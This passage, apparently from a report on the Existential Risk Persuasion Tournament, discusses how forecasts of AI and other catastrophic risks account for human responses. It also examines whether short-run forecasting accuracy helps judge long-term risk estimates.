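Lowering an estimate because people will respond to the danger can also double count that response. Past wars, famines and epidemics happened despite people's efforts to stop them, so a base rate that counts them already includes an ordinary human response. Only a better response than usual is a reason to go lower than the base rate. A forecast based only on AI's capabilities leaves the response out, so it probably does need to be adjusted downward.

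Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that forecasters are poor judges of how they will react to policy. Worried participants often said in advance that particular new policies would hardly change their estimates. Yet the three who credited policymakers lowered theirs within two months, mostly because officials and the public had started to pay attention.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe?

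The accuracy of XPT participants so far, on AI and other subjects, gives little reason to prefer higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 with the same person's estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

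In this tournament, the more accurate participants weren't noticeably more or less worried than the rest. This undermines a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, which is that superforecasters have the better record. But the result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to judging long-term risk, or that the truth lies halfway between the groups' estimates.

Luck could easily hide a real connection. If R is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting skill, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

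observed correlation = true correlation × √R.

Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study would miss the connection about half the time. A true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4, which the study would almost certainly have detected.

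Luck may well matter that much. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates contests between forecasters of different ability and finds that even 100 questions don't reliably separate skill from luck. The XPT had 38 resolved questions, though many asked for a range of numbers, which reveals more than a yes-or-no answer. Its main groups also differed very little in accuracy, which makes it hard to find out what the better forecasters believe.

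A single score for all subjects could also hide a connection, because a person might do very well on AI questions and badly on hydrogen questions. The experts' lead on the AI questions is more relevant to AI risk, but it is based on only four questions.

The laboratory trial gave a similar result on a narrower subject. The 15 people who forecast the trial's results most accurately put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. That difference is small compared with the spread of the forecasts, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%.

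*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record of forecasting the arrival of human-level AI. It says that moving from these questions to distant ones remains an open problem. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
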